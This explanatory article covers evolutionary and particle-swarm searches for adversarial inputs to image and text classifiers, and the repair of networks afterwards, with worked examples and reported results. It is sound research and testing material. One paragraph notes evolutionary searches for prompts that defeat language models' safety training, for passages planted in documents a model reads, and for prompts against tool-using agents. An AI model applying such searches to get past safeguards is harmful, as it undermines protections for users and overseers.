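# Metaheuristic search for adversarial inputs to deep neural networks, and the repair and retesting of the models

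## What are adversarial inputs, metaheuristic search and model repair?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training algorithm sets using examples. Such networks sort photographs, recognise traffic signs and transcribe speech, and all of them make mistakes. Some mistakes turn up only when somebody searches for them, because an input that a network handles correctly often lies very close to one that it gets wrong. An adversarial input causes a mistake of this kind. Somebody has altered it, usually slightly, so that the network gives a wrong answer although the right answer has not changed.

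Testers can look for such inputs with a metaheuristic, a general search procedure that improves candidate solutions by trial and error and needs no gradient. Genetic algorithms and particle swarms are examples. Engineers can then use the same procedures to search for new network weights that remove the errors, which is one form of model repair. Most of the evidence on both adversarial search and repair comes from image classifiers, so the definitions below use images.

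### Classifiers and adversarial inputs

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers and returns a shorter one. The input x holds the brightness of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, with three numbers per pixel for a colour picture. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels, so x contains 3,072 numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the network as a function F that turns x into one score per class. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the predicted label C(x) is the class with the highest score. A picture that gets 0.90 for "horse" and 0.06 for "dog" receives the label "horse".

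Now take an input x that the network classifies correctly as class y. An adversarial input is x + δ, where the perturbation δ meets two conditions:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε  and  C(x + δ) ≠ y

The first condition limits the size of the change to at most ε, the perturbation budget. The second requires a wrong label. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of attack methods, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) call this kind of attack untargeted because any wrong class will do. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class t, so that C(x + δ) = t.

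Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, clip every altered pixel to the range from 0 to 1 so that the result is still a valid image, and they attack only images that the classifier originally got right. Including misclassified images can inflate the attack success rate (the share of inputs for which an attack finds an adversarial version within the budget). Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker free to choose the easiest wrong class needs no change for the other 20% of images.

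### Measuring the size of a change

The subscript p in ‖δ‖ₚ stands for the choice of norm, the rule for measuring δ. Three norms are common. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel. Consider a grey image with only three pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and three ways to alter it:

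| Perturbation δ | Altered image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.5, 0.9) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| (0.3, 0, −0.4) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |

An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows only the perturbation in the second row, which changes every pixel slightly. An L0 budget of one pixel allows only the perturbation in the first row, even though it takes a dark pixel most of the way to white. The budgets also differ in shape. For a three-pixel image, the L∞ budget is a cube around the original and the L2 budget is a ball. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) shows the one-pixel budget as three perpendicular lines that cross at the original.

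Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these norms measures what a person would notice, and leave the search for a better measure to later work. A small ε is used as a proxy for the judgement that the right answer has not changed, and it becomes less reliable as ε grows. The choice of ε can also determine the result of an experiment. On CIFAR-10, Zarzecki and Arabas found that every optimiser they tried was effectively blocked at an L∞ budget of 0.01, while at 0.1 and 0.2 most of them changed the predicted label on the majority of images. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

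### Gradients, scores or labels

How a tester can search depends on their access to the network. A tester who has the weights has white-box access and can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the scores would change if each pixel changed slightly. One gradient computation covers every pixel, so an attack can then shift them all in the damaging direction in a single step.

Black-box search does not use the network's weights or gradients. Zheng and colleagues divide it by feedback into score-based attacks, which use the score of every class, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. They also include transfer-based attacks, in which the attacker builds the adversarial input on a substitute network and then tries it on the real one.

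Population-based search normally needs the model's scores. Suppose two altered copies of the horse photograph score 0.88 and 0.71 for "horse". Both are still labelled "horse", but the second is closer to a label change, so the search can build on it. With labels alone, there would be no way to tell which copy is closer. Score-based attacks commonly track the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the second copy scores 0.20 for "dog", its margin is 0.51. The label changes once the margin falls below zero.

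Decision-based methods use only the labels that the network outputs. They start with an input that the network already gets wrong and move it closer to the original input for as long as the answer stays wrong. The October 2026 survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues) lists two evolutionary methods that need only labels, SparseEvo and EvoIBA.

Each evaluation of the network on one candidate input is a query. A black-box attack usually has a query budget as well as a perturbation budget. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on defending against score-based attacks, defines such an attack as successful if it reaches a negative margin within n queries.

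An adversarial input proves that the network has an error, and anyone can check it with a single query. A failed search, however, may only mean that the search was weak. For example, a defence called defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's three new attacks then found adversarial inputs for every image on the defended networks.

### The search loop and what it costs

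A metaheuristic of the kind used here keeps a population, a set of candidate solutions that it improves together. For an attack, each candidate is a perturbation δ. The fitness function turns each candidate into the number that the search tries to raise or lower, such as the margin. Most of the algorithms in this field fit one loop:

1. Create N candidates, usually at random within the perturbation budget.
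2. Run the network on each candidate and compute its fitness.
3. Produce the next population. A genetic algorithm selects the fitter candidates, recombines them and makes random changes. A particle swarm keeps all its candidates and moves each one towards the best position it has visited and the best position that any member has visited.
4. Go back to step 2.
5. Stop when a candidate changes the label, or after T iterations.

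If every candidate costs one query per iteration, the cost is simple to work out:

queries = population size × iterations = N × T

Su and colleagues used 400 candidates and at most 100 iterations, or 40,000 queries for one image and one target class, plus 400 for the starting population. Zarzecki and Arabas allowed 500 candidates and 500 iterations, or 250,000 queries. Both figures are maximums if the search can stop at its first success. The formula underestimates the count for methods that use several queries per new candidate, a possibility that *Dashed Line Defense* mentions.

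Apart from the missing gradient, the usual reason to use population search despite this drawback is that a search that only ever improves one candidate can get stuck. Zarzecki and Arabas tested this with a simple local search, which raises randomly chosen pixels one at a time until the label changes and then reduces each change as far as it can. They ran it on each image with 1,000 random seeds. The runs ended in different perturbations of different quality, so the problem has many local optima. This is a good argument for population search when the aim is the smallest possible perturbation, but a weaker one when any wrong answer within the budget will do, since many perturbations then count as success and a method that uses less computation may find one.

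### Repairing a trained network

Once a tester has found a set of failures, engineers can try to repair the model. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) defines this task as using a set of a model M's mispredictions to turn M into a model M′ intended to get those cases right. Engineers may improve the data and retrain, or directly correct particular layers or neurons. The study distinguishes this from program repair, in which engineers change the source code that trains the model.

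In practice, model repair involves more than correcting errors, which is all the definition mentions. It also has to keep the rest of the network's behaviour as it was. This is difficult because a network's errors emerge from training, whereas a programmer who finds a bug in ordinary code can usually find the faulty line, compare it with what the program was supposed to do, and rewrite it. As Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) write in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, "Code is written, while DNNs are trained" (DNN stands for deep neural network). Developers expect some mistakes from the start. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) chose one of their test networks as an example of near state-of-the-art performance, although its top answer was wrong 42.6% of the time on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

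There is no written specification of what makes a picture one of a horse, so labelled examples have to serve as the specification. Sohn and colleagues use the inputs that the network gets wrong to guide the correction, and a sample of those it gets right to protect existing behaviour. There is also no catalogue of known faults for testing repair methods, so they had to make their own by stopping training early. Most importantly, a network has no faulty line of code. The same weights affect the answers to many inputs, so a change that corrects one answer can spoil another. Fault localisation, the step in which a repair method picks out the weights to change, identifies weights that are likely to be responsible but does not prove that they are.

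When a metaheuristic does the repair, the search loop stays the same, but each candidate is now a list of new values for the chosen weights. Evaluating a candidate also takes more computation, because the altered network has to run on all the failing and passing inputs in the sample. With a sample of 200 inputs, each candidate takes 200 runs, whereas a candidate in an attack takes one.

### Find, repair, retest

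Search and repair form a cycle. A tester searches for failures, an engineer repairs the model, and the tester retests it. Rechecking the original failures is the easy part. The tester also has to look for regressions, which are inputs that the original model got right and the repaired model gets wrong, and run a new search to see whether it still finds failures. The work of You and colleagues adds fairness, meaning that accuracy for one group of people should not drop relative to overall accuracy. The cycle can start before or after a model is released. Sohn and colleagues call repair corrective when the failing input comes from the training data, and adaptive when a new input, perhaps after deployment, reveals the error.

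An early experiment shows why a repaired model needs a new search, since the same repair worked on one network and failed on another, and only a new search could reveal the difference. Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to create "fooling images", patterns that no person would recognise but that a network assigned to a familiar class with near certainty. (These are not adversarial inputs in the strict sense, because there is no original image with a right answer to preserve.) They added the images to the training data as an extra class, retrained the network and evolved new images against it. For a network that reads handwritten digits, 15 rounds of this did not help. Evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence, even though fooling images by then made up a quarter of the training set. For the ImageNet network, a single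 round reduced the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspected that the results differed because evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

### From fooling images to AI agents

Carlini and Wagner credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing adversarial examples in image classification, and many of the early methods for making them used gradients. Researchers began using evolutionary search in 2014 to generate fooling images. In 2017, Su and colleagues changed labels by altering a single pixel, using differential evolution, a population method that builds new candidates by combining existing ones. Genetic and swarm attacks followed in 2018 and 2019, including GenAttack, which uses class scores to evolve perturbations of whole images, and a genetic search for word substitutions that mislead language classifiers.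 In December 2019, Sohn and colleagues applied particle swarm search to the network's weights in their repair tool, Arachne.

As of October 2026, researchers apply the loop to much more than images. Dong and colleagues describe evolutionary attacks on speech recognisers, graph models and malware detectors, where a candidate program must still work while evading the detector. In attacks on language models, the candidates are prompts meant to defeat safety training, or passages planted in documents that a model uses. Some searches against AI agents score a prompt by the sequence of tool calls it triggers. For defence, researchers evolve training examples, network architectures, training strategies and safeguards for deployed systems. Dong and colleagues also cover systems that make lasting changes to themselves, where the difficulty is deciding which changes to keep.

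Their four headings for defences do not include direct repair of misclassifications. The nearest entries deal with removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker planted during training. Research on repair developed largely in a different community. Of the 36 repair approaches that You and colleagues collected, 72% appeared at software engineering or formal methods venues.

In their survey, Dong and colleagues are cautious about how much of the attacks' success to credit to evolutionary search, because results also depend on how a method represents its candidates, the fitness function, the quality of the feedback and the query budget. They call for more controlled comparisons with other kinds of black-box search, since existing studies often vary several of these factors at once.

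## How does a particle swarm find an input that a network gets wrong?

Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) keeps the same candidates throughout and moves them around the search space. Russell Eberhart and James Kennedy introduced the method in 1995, modelling it on flocking birds. Each candidate, or particle, has a position and a velocity. In an attack on an image classifier, a particle's position is one perturbation δ, which for a CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 small changes. Only the positions with the best fitness so far guide the swarm.

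### The update rule

At every iteration, each particle gets a new velocity and then a new position:

v ← χ [ v + u₁(p − δ) + u₂(g − δ) ]

δ ← δ + v

Here p is the best position this particle has visited and g is the best position any particle in the swarm has visited. The first term inside the brackets, v, continues the previous movement. The second pulls the particle towards p and the third pulls it towards g, and both pulls grow with distance. The multipliers u₁ and u₂ are random numbers, u₁ between 0 and φ₁ and u₂ between 0 and φ₂, drawn again for every coordinate at every step. Without this randomness, two particles with the same position, velocity and p would follow the same path.

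The factor χ (chi) is there to stop the swarm from flying apart. The original algorithm had no such factor. With both coefficients at 2.0, velocities quickly exploded to large values, as van den Bergh and Engelbrecht recount in *Particle Swarm Optimiser Convergence Proof* (2010). Researchers first dealt with this by capping each component of the velocity. Clerc and Kennedy (2002), in *The Particle Swarm*, regarded the need for a cap as a defect of the algorithm and analysed the path of a single particle to understand it. The result is the constriction factor:

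χ = 2 / (φ − 2 + √(φ² − 4φ)),  where φ = φ₁ + φ₂ and φ > 4

With the usual setting of φ₁ = φ₂ = 2.05, φ is 4.1, the square root is 0.640, and χ is 2 / 2.740, or 0.730.

φ is easy to misread as the value of each coefficient instead of their sum. Clerc (2004) defines it as the sum in the slides *Particle Swarm optimisation*, as does the documentation of QuantLib, a finance software library, which attributes the value of 2.05 for each coefficient to Clerc and Kennedy. The 2019 preprint on Arachne, the repair tool of Sohn and colleagues, instead prints φ = φ₁ = φ₂ and sets both coefficients to 4.1. This still gives a χ of 0.730, but it makes both pulls twice as strong as the formula assumes. The correct χ for coefficients that sum to 8.2 is 0.166. Sohn and colleagues also bounded the velocity, so χ was not the only limit on their swarm's movement.

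Many papers on attacks use another form of the rule, which multiplies the old velocity by an inertia weight ω and the two pulls by separate coefficients c₁ and c₂. Each coefficient is also multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. The two forms are equivalent when ω = χ, c₁ = χφ₁ and c₂ = χφ₂. The usual constriction settings give an ω of 0.730 and a c₁ and c₂ of about 1.50.

An attack needs a few additions to this rule. After each move, it clips the perturbation to the budget, so under an L∞ budget a coordinate that has gone past ε returns to ε. It also keeps every altered pixel within the valid range. Standard PSO starts its particles at random positions, but attacks often start them close to the original input to keep the final change small. The search stops when a particle changes the label or after a maximum number of iterations, and some attacks also stop after a fixed number of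 iterations without improvement.

### Two steps of a swarm, worked through

Suppose an attack may alter only two pixels, by δ₁ and δ₂, each by at most 0.1 in either direction. Near this image the margin, which must fall below zero for the label to change, happens to be

margin = 0.25 − 2δ₁ + δ₂

The swarm has no access to this formula. It only receives the margin for each position it tries.

One particle is at rest at (0.02, 0.01). Its own best position is (0.04, 0.00) and the swarm's best is (0.08, −0.06). The coefficients are the usual 2.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, every random multiplier is 1, close to its average of 1.025.

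For the first pixel, the new velocity is 0.730 × [0 + (0.04 − 0.02) + (0.08 − 0.02)], or 0.058. For the second, it is 0.730 × [0 + (0.00 − 0.01) + (−0.06 − 0.01)], or −0.058. The particle moves to (0.078, −0.048), where the margin is 0.045. The new position becomes p because this margin is better than the particle's previous best, but g does not change because the swarm's best is still better.

In the second step, the particle is already at p and close to g, so the pull towards p is zero, the pull towards g is weak, and nearly all of the movement comes from the old velocity. The first pixel gets a velocity of 0.730 × (0.0584 + 0 + 0.0016) = 0.044, which would take it to 0.122, so the attack clips it to 0.1. The second gets a velocity of 0.730 × (−0.0584 + 0 − 0.0116) = −0.051 and ends at −0.099. The margin is now −0.049 and the label has changed.

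| Position | δ₁ | δ₂ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.220 |
| Particle's own best at the start | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| Swarm's best | 0.080 | −0.060 | 0.030 |
| After step 1 | 0.078 | −0.048 | 0.045 |
| After step 2, clipped | 0.100 | −0.099 | −0.049 |

The swarm had not visited a successful position before the second step. The particle found one because it overshot the swarm's best position and kept moving in a direction that had been lowering the margin. Only a triangle in one corner of the allowed square gives a negative margin. It covers 1/64 of the area, so random guesses would need 64 queries on average.

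The first step depends a good deal on the random multipliers. If all of them had been at their maximum of 2.05, the step would have carried the particle past both limits. Clipping would then have put it at (0.1, −0.1), where the margin is −0.05, the lowest value the budget allows.

### Why swarms stall

On a real classifier, with thousands of input values and a nonlinear margin, a swarm can settle before it finds a misclassified input, which is called premature convergence. This can happen when one particle reaches a fairly good position and the rest gather around it. When a particle sits at the swarm's best position and has never visited a better one, both differences in the update rule are zero and only χv is left. The velocity then shrinks by 27% at each step, so after ten steps 4% of it remains, whether or not the label has changed.

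A common precaution is to have each particle take g from a few neighbours instead of from the whole swarm, so that a mediocre position cannot attract every particle at once. Clerc's slides list a swarm of 20 and a neighbourhood of three among the usual settings.

The update rule causes another problem in high dimensions. If all the particles have the same value in some coordinate, and no velocity there, both pulls in that coordinate are zero and stay zero. For example, ten particles might start at rest as copies of a CIFAR-10 picture, each with a random 5% of its 3,072 values altered. About 60% of the values (0.95 to the power of 10) would then be unaltered in all ten copies, and the update rule alone could never alter them. A larger swarm would leave fewer values unaltered, but each extra particle adds one query per iteration.

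So a practical attack has to add a source of new changes, reduce the number of coordinates, or do both. The published PSO attacks differ mostly in how they do this.

### AdversarialPSO

AdversarialPSO, a black-box attack on image classifiers from 2019, used swarms of only ten particles on small pictures. Each particle starts as the original image with some of its values shifted by one step. The fitness function rewards progress towards a wrong label and subtracts a penalty for L2 distance from the original. The attack uses only the sign of each velocity component and moves the pixel by a fixed step in that direction. This prevents large velocities from moving a pixel too far at once, but it also discards information about how far away the best positions are.

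Several additions help the attack avoid stalling. If five iterations pass without improvement, the attack doubles its step size and its L∞ limit. It occasionally mutates a particle by shifting a random subset of its values in random directions, which can change pixels that no particle has altered yet. It also makes two extra queries per iteration, one at the centre of the swarm and one a single step from the original image towards the swarm's best position. The ordinary rule would not try these positions, and the second sometimes gives an adversarial input with a very small change.

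Once the label has changed, a clean-up stage removes unnecessary alterations to the image. It repeatedly halves the difference from the original image until the correct label returns, then undoes the last halving. The developers saved almost a third of the queries by first testing which altered values they could restore fully to the original.

They ran the attack on the first 1,000 correctly classified test pictures from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on 150 pictures from ImageNet with a swarm of 20. For targeted attacks, they tried all nine wrong classes on each of 111 pictures from CIFAR-10 and 111 from MNIST.

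| Data set | Goal | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Any wrong class | 96.3% | 593 | 4.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Any wrong class | 99.6% | 1,224 | 1.41 |
| ImageNet | Any wrong class | 82.0% | 2,833 | 3.83 |
| MNIST | One chosen class | 72.6% | 1,882 | 4.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | One chosen class | 72.0% | 6,512 | 2.93 |

The changes to the digits are not small. An L2 distance of 4.14 on an MNIST image of 784 pixels is the same as changing every pixel by 0.15.

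The L∞ limit doubles whenever the swarm gets stuck, so these success rates were not measured at a fixed perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 the limit started at 0.05 and reached 0.1 after one doubling and 0.2 after two. Most of the optimisers that Zarzecki and Arabas tried also did well at those larger budgets, so the 99.6% success rate is weak evidence that particle swarms are especially effective.

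The same developers ran a smaller experiment on 100 random CIFAR-10 images. It is more informative because they kept the budget fixed and left out the growing step and the clean-up stage. The swarms below altered 10% of the values at a time.

| Particles | L∞ budget | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 63% | 215 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 90% | 912 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 96% | 1,618 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 90% | 2,184 |
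| 100 | 0.075 | 83% | 2,764 |

A ten-particle swarm fails on more than a third of the pictures even with a generous query budget. Larger swarms do much better, but the number of queries they need rises almost in proportion to their size. When the ten-particle swarm altered all the values at once instead of 10% of them, its success rate fell from 63% to 43%. The developers attribute the drop to the distance penalty, which grows with every altered value and can cancel out the gain from a more damaging perturbation.

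### Grouping pixels

SWISS, a variant of AdversarialPSO, treats neighbouring values as a group. It cuts the image into consecutive stretches of random length and assigns one to each particle, which pushes all the values in its stretch to their limits. If this changes the label, the stretch contains something the network relies on. SWISS keeps those stretches, divides them among the particles again and repeats until it cannot narrow the region further. With two particles, this is close to a binary search.

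In untargeted attacks, SWISS succeeded on 100% of the MNIST pictures and 99.8% of the CIFAR-10 ones, though it took more queries than the ordinary version, averaging 3,043 and 2,457. On ImageNet it reached 70.7% with 8,429 queries. When it had to produce one chosen class, it succeeded on only 19.4% of the MNIST pictures and 31.9% of the CIFAR-10 ones. This is roughly as expected, since pushing a whole region to its limits works well for destroying the evidence for the right class but poorly for building up evidence for a particular wrong one.

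A revised version of AdversarialPSO, published in 2020, made grouping part of the main attack. It divides the image into blocks and gives each particle a different set of them. All the pixels in a block move together, so with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image would form 64 blocks. At every iteration, each particle receives new blocks, and directions that no other particle has, so the swarm keeps producing changes that the pulls towards p and g could not. The blocks get smaller as the search goes on. The attack also reverses any move that makes the fitness worse, because the developers noticed that the opposite move usually improves it.

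The revised attack succeeded on 98.5% of images from MNIST, 94.9% from CIFAR-10 and 96.9% from ImageNet. Its success rate was 15 points higher than the 2019 version's on ImageNet, which has by far the largest images, and about five points lower on CIFAR-10. Grouping seems to help most on images with the most pixels, although the two versions also differ in other ways. In 2019 the developers claimed that their attack needed substantially fewer queries than the best existing attacks, but in 2020 they claimed only that it needed a number comparable to earlier work.

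PSO can also work without scores. *Improved Adversarial Attack against Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2020) combines it with a decision-based method, the Biased Boundary Attack. In tests on ImageNet, choosing a better misclassified image to start from reduced the number of queries, and adding the swarm made the search converge faster.

### Choosing the pixels first: mFI-PSO

A tester who has the network's weights can reduce the number of coordinates more directly. *mFI-PSO* (Shu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) uses gradients to pick the most sensitive pixels, then uses a swarm to search for how to change them. This makes it a white-box attack, unlike AdversarialPSO or *Attacking Black-Box Image Classifiers with Particle Swarm Optimization* (2019), which moves all the pixels at once.

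To rank the pixels they compute an influence measure (the "mFI" of the name) for each one. Let ω be a small change to one pixel value and f the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. For a single value, the measure is

influence = (∂f/∂ω)² / Σ P(y) (∂ log P(y)/∂ω)²

where the sum runs over all classes y. The numerator is the squared gradient, which other attacks use directly. The denominator measures how much the whole set of class probabilities shifts. Dividing by it makes the result independent of the scale on which one measures the pixel, so a mere change of units cannot alter the ranking.

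The swarm then searches over the m highest-ranked values, with an inertia weight of 0.6 and both coefficients set to 2. It minimises a weighted sum of a misclassification loss and the L2 size of the perturbation, with much more weight on the loss. In the simplest case, the loss is the gap between the two highest class probabilities while the right class ranks first, and zero otherwise.

Shu and colleagues chose PSO because it does not require the loss to be smooth, which lets a tester set goals that are awkward to express for a gradient method. A tester can fix the number of altered pixel values, the wrong class and the probability the network should assign to it. In demonstrations on single images they altered one, three or seven values, and in others they produced wrong answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99. The fixed-probability demonstrations needed between 200 and 1,000 particles,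 many times the size of AdversarialPSO's swarms. Shu and colleagues give no query counts, so it is unclear how much extra computation this flexibility requires.

With an L∞ budget of 0.15, mFI-PSO succeeded on 97.5% of the MNIST test images it attacked and 92.7% of the CIFAR-10 ones. On the same CIFAR-10 images, the best of five gradient-based attacks to respect the budget, all run with a toolbox's default settings, succeeded on 68.4%. The 92.7% rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the images were chosen for being easy to attack. Shu and colleagues used their influence measure to select images as well as pixels, and the CIFAR-10 figure comes from 1,008 test images, about 11% of those that the network classified correctly. Their selection procedure also requires the target class, by default the second most probable, to have a probability of at least 0.2 before the attack begins.

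### Searching over words

A word is either replaced or not, so text doesn't allow the small numerical changes that images do. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) therefore redefined position and velocity in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*. A position is a whole sentence with one coordinate per word, and each coordinate can be the original word or one of its substitutes. Velocity is a number for each word that determines how likely the word is to change. The fitness is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label.

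They find the substitutes in HowNet, a dictionary that labels each sense of a word with sememes, the smallest units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if they are the same part of speech and each have a sense labelled with the same sememes. This gives 11 to 14 substitutes per word on average, compared with three or four from the synonym dictionary WordNet or from a method based on word vectors and a language model. WordNet has no substitutes for "pie", for example, while HowNet has dozens of foods, including cake, pizza and ham.

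The velocity of a word follows this rule:

v ← ωv + (1 − ω) [ I(p, w) + I(g, w) ]

Here w is the current word, and p and g are the words in the same position in the particle's best sentence and the swarm's best sentence. I is 1 if the two words it compares match and −1 if they differ. The algorithm chooses at random whether to move the particle towards the particle's best sentence. If so, it copies each word from that sentence with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ). It then does the same with the swarm's best sentence.

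The signs in this formula look reversed. With a velocity of zero and an inertia weight of 0.8, if the current word differs from the word in both best sentences, the new velocity is −0.4 and the chance of copying is 40%. If it matches both, the chance is 60%, but copying an identical word has no effect. The printed rule therefore makes useful changes less likely, whereas the opposite signs would act like the pull in ordinary PSO. This may be only a slip in the paper, and the printed rule still moves sentences towards the best ones, but more slowly.

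Zang and colleagues delay convergence by changing three parameters during the run. The inertia weight and the probability of moving towards the particle's own best sentence both fall from 0.8 to 0.2, while the probability of moving towards the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Particles therefore explore separately at first and gather later.

The search also mutates particles by replacing a random word. This introduces new substitutions, which are needed because each particle starts with only one changed word, and copying from the best sentences only spreads substitutions that some particle already has. The probability of mutation is 1 − 2 × (changed words / all words), with a minimum of zero. For a 20-word sentence with five changed words it is 50%, and it reaches zero once half of the words are different.

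With 60 particles and at most 20 iterations, one attack makes at most about 1,200 queries. Zang and colleagues tested the attack on two kinds of language network, BiLSTM and BERT, using texts of 10 to 100 words that the networks classified correctly. It could change at most a quarter of the words in each text.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 100% | 98.7% |
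| Short sentences, positive or negative (SST-2) | 93.8% | 91.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 73.4% | 78.9% |

The search succeeds less often on shorter texts. In a ten-word sentence, the limit of changing a quarter of the words allows only two substitutions, so the swarm has few combinations to try.

*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) points out that an attack's search algorithm is independent of how it chooses substitute words, so researchers can vary the two separately. When Zang and colleagues kept the WordNet synonyms and replaced a genetic algorithm with PSO, success rates against BERT rose by 3.3 points on IMDB, 2.5 on SST-2 and 6.6 on SNLI. When they kept PSO and replaced the synonyms with HowNet's substitutes, the rates rose by a further 2.5, 10.3 and 16.3 points. Against BERT, the larger choice of words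 contributed much more than the better search on SST-2 and SNLI, and slightly less on IMDB.

A larger choice of words also makes it easier to change a sentence's meaning, in which case the network may be right to change its answer. Zang and colleagues had crowd workers label 200 of the altered SST-2 sentences. For attacks on BERT, the workers gave 72.0% of the sentences their original label, compared with 90.0% for unaltered sentences. If only those sentences count as successes, the success rate drops from 91.2% to about 66%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since the workers also disagreed with the labels on one in ten unaltered sentences.

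## How do genetic algorithms, differential evolution and evolution strategies search differently?

Most population methods replace their candidates rather than moving them as a particle swarm does, and they differ mainly in how they generate the replacements. A genetic algorithm recombines existing candidates and changes them randomly. Differential evolution shifts one candidate by the difference between two others. An evolution strategy draws candidates from a probability distribution, then adjusts the distribution based on which ones did well.

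### Genetic algorithms and GenAttack

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used a genetic algorithm to push an image into one chosen wrong class t. On small pictures the population is only six. Each member starts as the original image plus random noise on every value, within the L∞ budget. One generation then works like this:

1. Run the network on every candidate. The fitness is log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability the network gives to class t.
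2. If the fittest candidate already gets the label t, stop. Otherwise copy it unchanged into the next generation, a precaution known as elitism.
3. For each of the other five places, pick two parents at random, with better odds for fitter candidates.
4. Build a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other (crossover).
5. Give each value of the child a 5% chance of receiving new random noise (mutation), then clip the child to the budget.

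In step 3, a candidate's chance of selection is proportional to e^(fitness/T), where the temperature T controls how strongly the search favours the best candidates. At T = 1, a candidate with a 10% probability for the target class is chosen as a parent 5.4 times as often as one with 2%.

The crossover rule looks wrong as printed. The child gets each value from parent 1 with probability F₁ / (F₁ + F₂), where F is the fitness, presumably so that the fitter parent contributes more. But this fitness is negative whenever P is below 50%, and the attack stops before P gets any higher. The two candidates above have fitness values of −2.20 and −3.89, so the child would get only 36% of its values from the fitter one. Using selection probabilities instead of raw fitness would raise that share to 84%. The attack still worked well in tests, so either the software differs from the paper or the exact mix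 matters less than selection and elitism.

Alzantot and colleagues chose a population of six after trying several sizes on 20 images. Larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries in total.

GenAttack needed two additions for ImageNet. A 299 by 299 pixel image has 268,203 values, too many for a handful of candidates to explore, so the attack evolves the noise on a coarser grid and enlarges it by interpolation, which gives each pixel a blend of the nearest grid values. The setting of 96 presumably means a 96 by 96 grid, or 27,648 values. The second addition is adaptive mutation. At first, half of the values mutate, by up to 40% of the budget. Whenever 100 generations pass without improvement, both figures shrink by a tenth, down to minimums of 10% and 15%. The reasoning is that large mutations give quick progress early on but later prevent further improvement. AdversarialPSO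 does the opposite and doubles its step size when it gets stuck.

On ImageNet, the two additions together cut the median number of queries from 97,493 to 11,081, and the success rate was 100% with or without them. The published figures do not separate their effects. On smaller images, without either addition, GenAttack succeeded on 100% of MNIST images with a median of 996 queries and on 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images with a median of 804.

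Alzantot and colleagues compare these figures with those of ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates the gradient by slightly changing one pixel value at a time. ZOO needed about two million queries on CIFAR-10, 2,568 times as many as GenAttack, so it was easy to beat on this measure. Two other attacks from the same period estimated the gradient more efficiently and needed 13,099 and 14,737 queries on ImageNet. GenAttack needed only 15% to 25% fewer queries than these two.

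### GenAttack against defences

Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without necessarily removing the network's errors. For example, bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to a coarser scale, so the tiny changes used to estimate the gradient usually disappear and the estimate is zero. GenAttack changes many values at once by larger amounts, and enough of these changes survive the rounding. The table also includes ensemble adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial inputs made with other models and doesn't hide gradients in this way.

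| Data set | Defence | L∞ budget | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 |
| CIFAR-10 | JPEG compression | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 |
| CIFAR-10 | Total variance minimisation | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 |
| ImageNet | None | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble adversarial training | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 |
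| ImageNet | Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 |
| ImageNet | JPEG compression | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 |

On ImageNet, ZOO's attack success rate was 8% against bit-depth reduction and 0% against JPEG compression. GenAttack's JPEG results are weaker evidence than its bit-depth results because they used three times the budget.

Total variance minimisation, a defence, drops half of an image's pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. The same image therefore gets a different score each time, so GenAttack has to average 32 queries to measure one candidate's fitness, and the attack needs far more queries overall. The defence also cut the network's accuracy on ordinary images from 80% to 40%, because nobody had retrained the network on reconstructed images.

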